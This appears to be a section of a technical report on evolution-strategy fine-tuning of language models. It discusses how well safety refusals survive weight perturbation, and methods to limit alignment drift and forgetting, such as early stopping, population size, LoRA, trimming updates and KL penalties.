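Results are better when safety is part of the objective. Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on safety data with backpropagation for 100 steps, then briefly continued on that data with a two-point zeroth-order method like MeZO. The zeroth-order steps left compliance with harmful requests almost unchanged in the unperturbed model, but usually lowered it when the model was perturbed afterwards. With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, the compliance rate measured by the classifier fell from 25.0% to 17.7%. In a version without layer selection, ten zeroth-order steps made refusals more robust than ten more steps of backpropagation did, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit. This is some of the best evidence that training on perturbed weights produces behaviour that survives perturbation. Liu and colleagues also report that using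 the zeroth-order method for all of safety training was ineffective because it converged too slowly and unsteadily.

Their experiment does not show whether existing safety behaviour survives ES training on some other reward, and no published test of that seems to exist. It does suggest, as a precaution, including harmful requests in the training prompts and using a reward that favours refusing them. Perturbations that weaken refusals will then score worse, and ES will tend to move away from them.

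### Ways to reduce the drift

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to stop training earlier. In the four-task sequence, 300 ES steps per task caused clear losses on earlier tasks, while 100 steps caused much smaller ones. Abdi and colleagues could have stopped at about 200 steps with almost all of the Countdown gain and a smaller loss on HellaSwag. Stopping early can reduce accuracy on tasks that the model learns slowly. On chemistry, ES reached 68.1% after 100 steps and 76.5% after 300. Early stopping may also come too late to prevent some changes in behaviour. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning with backpropagation and found that substantial alignment drift can appear by the time a model has learned the task.

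Larger populations should help as well, according to the formula. The useful part of an ES step grows with $\alpha$ but hardly depends on $N$, so progress on the task is roughly proportional to $\alpha T$. Rewriting the squared drift in terms of that progress gives

$$\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N} = \frac{(\alpha T)^2\, d}{N T}$$

For a given amount of progress, the drift depends only on $NT$, the total number of perturbed models that the run evaluates. Doubling the population, or halving the step size and training for twice as long, halves the squared drift but doubles the number of evaluations. Reducing the ES distance from 87 to GRPO's 1 would therefore take about 7,600 times as many evaluations.

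Choosing the population size by reward alone can lead to more forgetting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 16 perturbed models per step earned almost the same training reward as 64. By the formula, the model would drift twice as far with 16 as with 64.

Searching fewer parameters reduces $d$. With the same step size, perturbing 7 million LoRA parameters instead of 4 billion weights would shorten the random walk by a factor of about 24, although distances in LoRA matrices and in full weights are not quite comparable. ESSA, which adjusts only a few thousand parameters, changed its LoRA update less than LoRA-GRPO did, but it also gained less reward.

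Another option is to undo part of the update after training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reset the smallest weight changes to zero. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, resetting 79% of the changes kept 89% of the GSM8K gain. The study concludes that a small subset of the weights carries the improvement, but an evenly spread signal could produce the same result, because a weight is more likely to end up with a large change when signal and noise push it the same way. If the noise is roughly normal, the remaining changes would carry about 70% of an evenly spread signal, the same as their share of the squared distance. Resetting shortened the total distance by only 16%, and the study does not report whether the trimmed models forgot less.

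Good evidence supports KL control in training with backpropagation. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* found that stronger KL penalties generally reduced the alignment drift from supervised fine-tuning in both model families it tested. The closest evidence for zeroth-order methods comes from the online version of ComPO, where KL damping improved chat scores but retention was not tested. For ES, the choice of prompts probably matters as much as the strength of the penalty. On Countdown, the ES model drifted less than the GRPO model on the training task but more on the other three, so a penalty computed only on Countdown prompts would have missed most of the problem. A penalty for preference training would need to cover a broad set of prompts, including harmful requests that the model should refuse.
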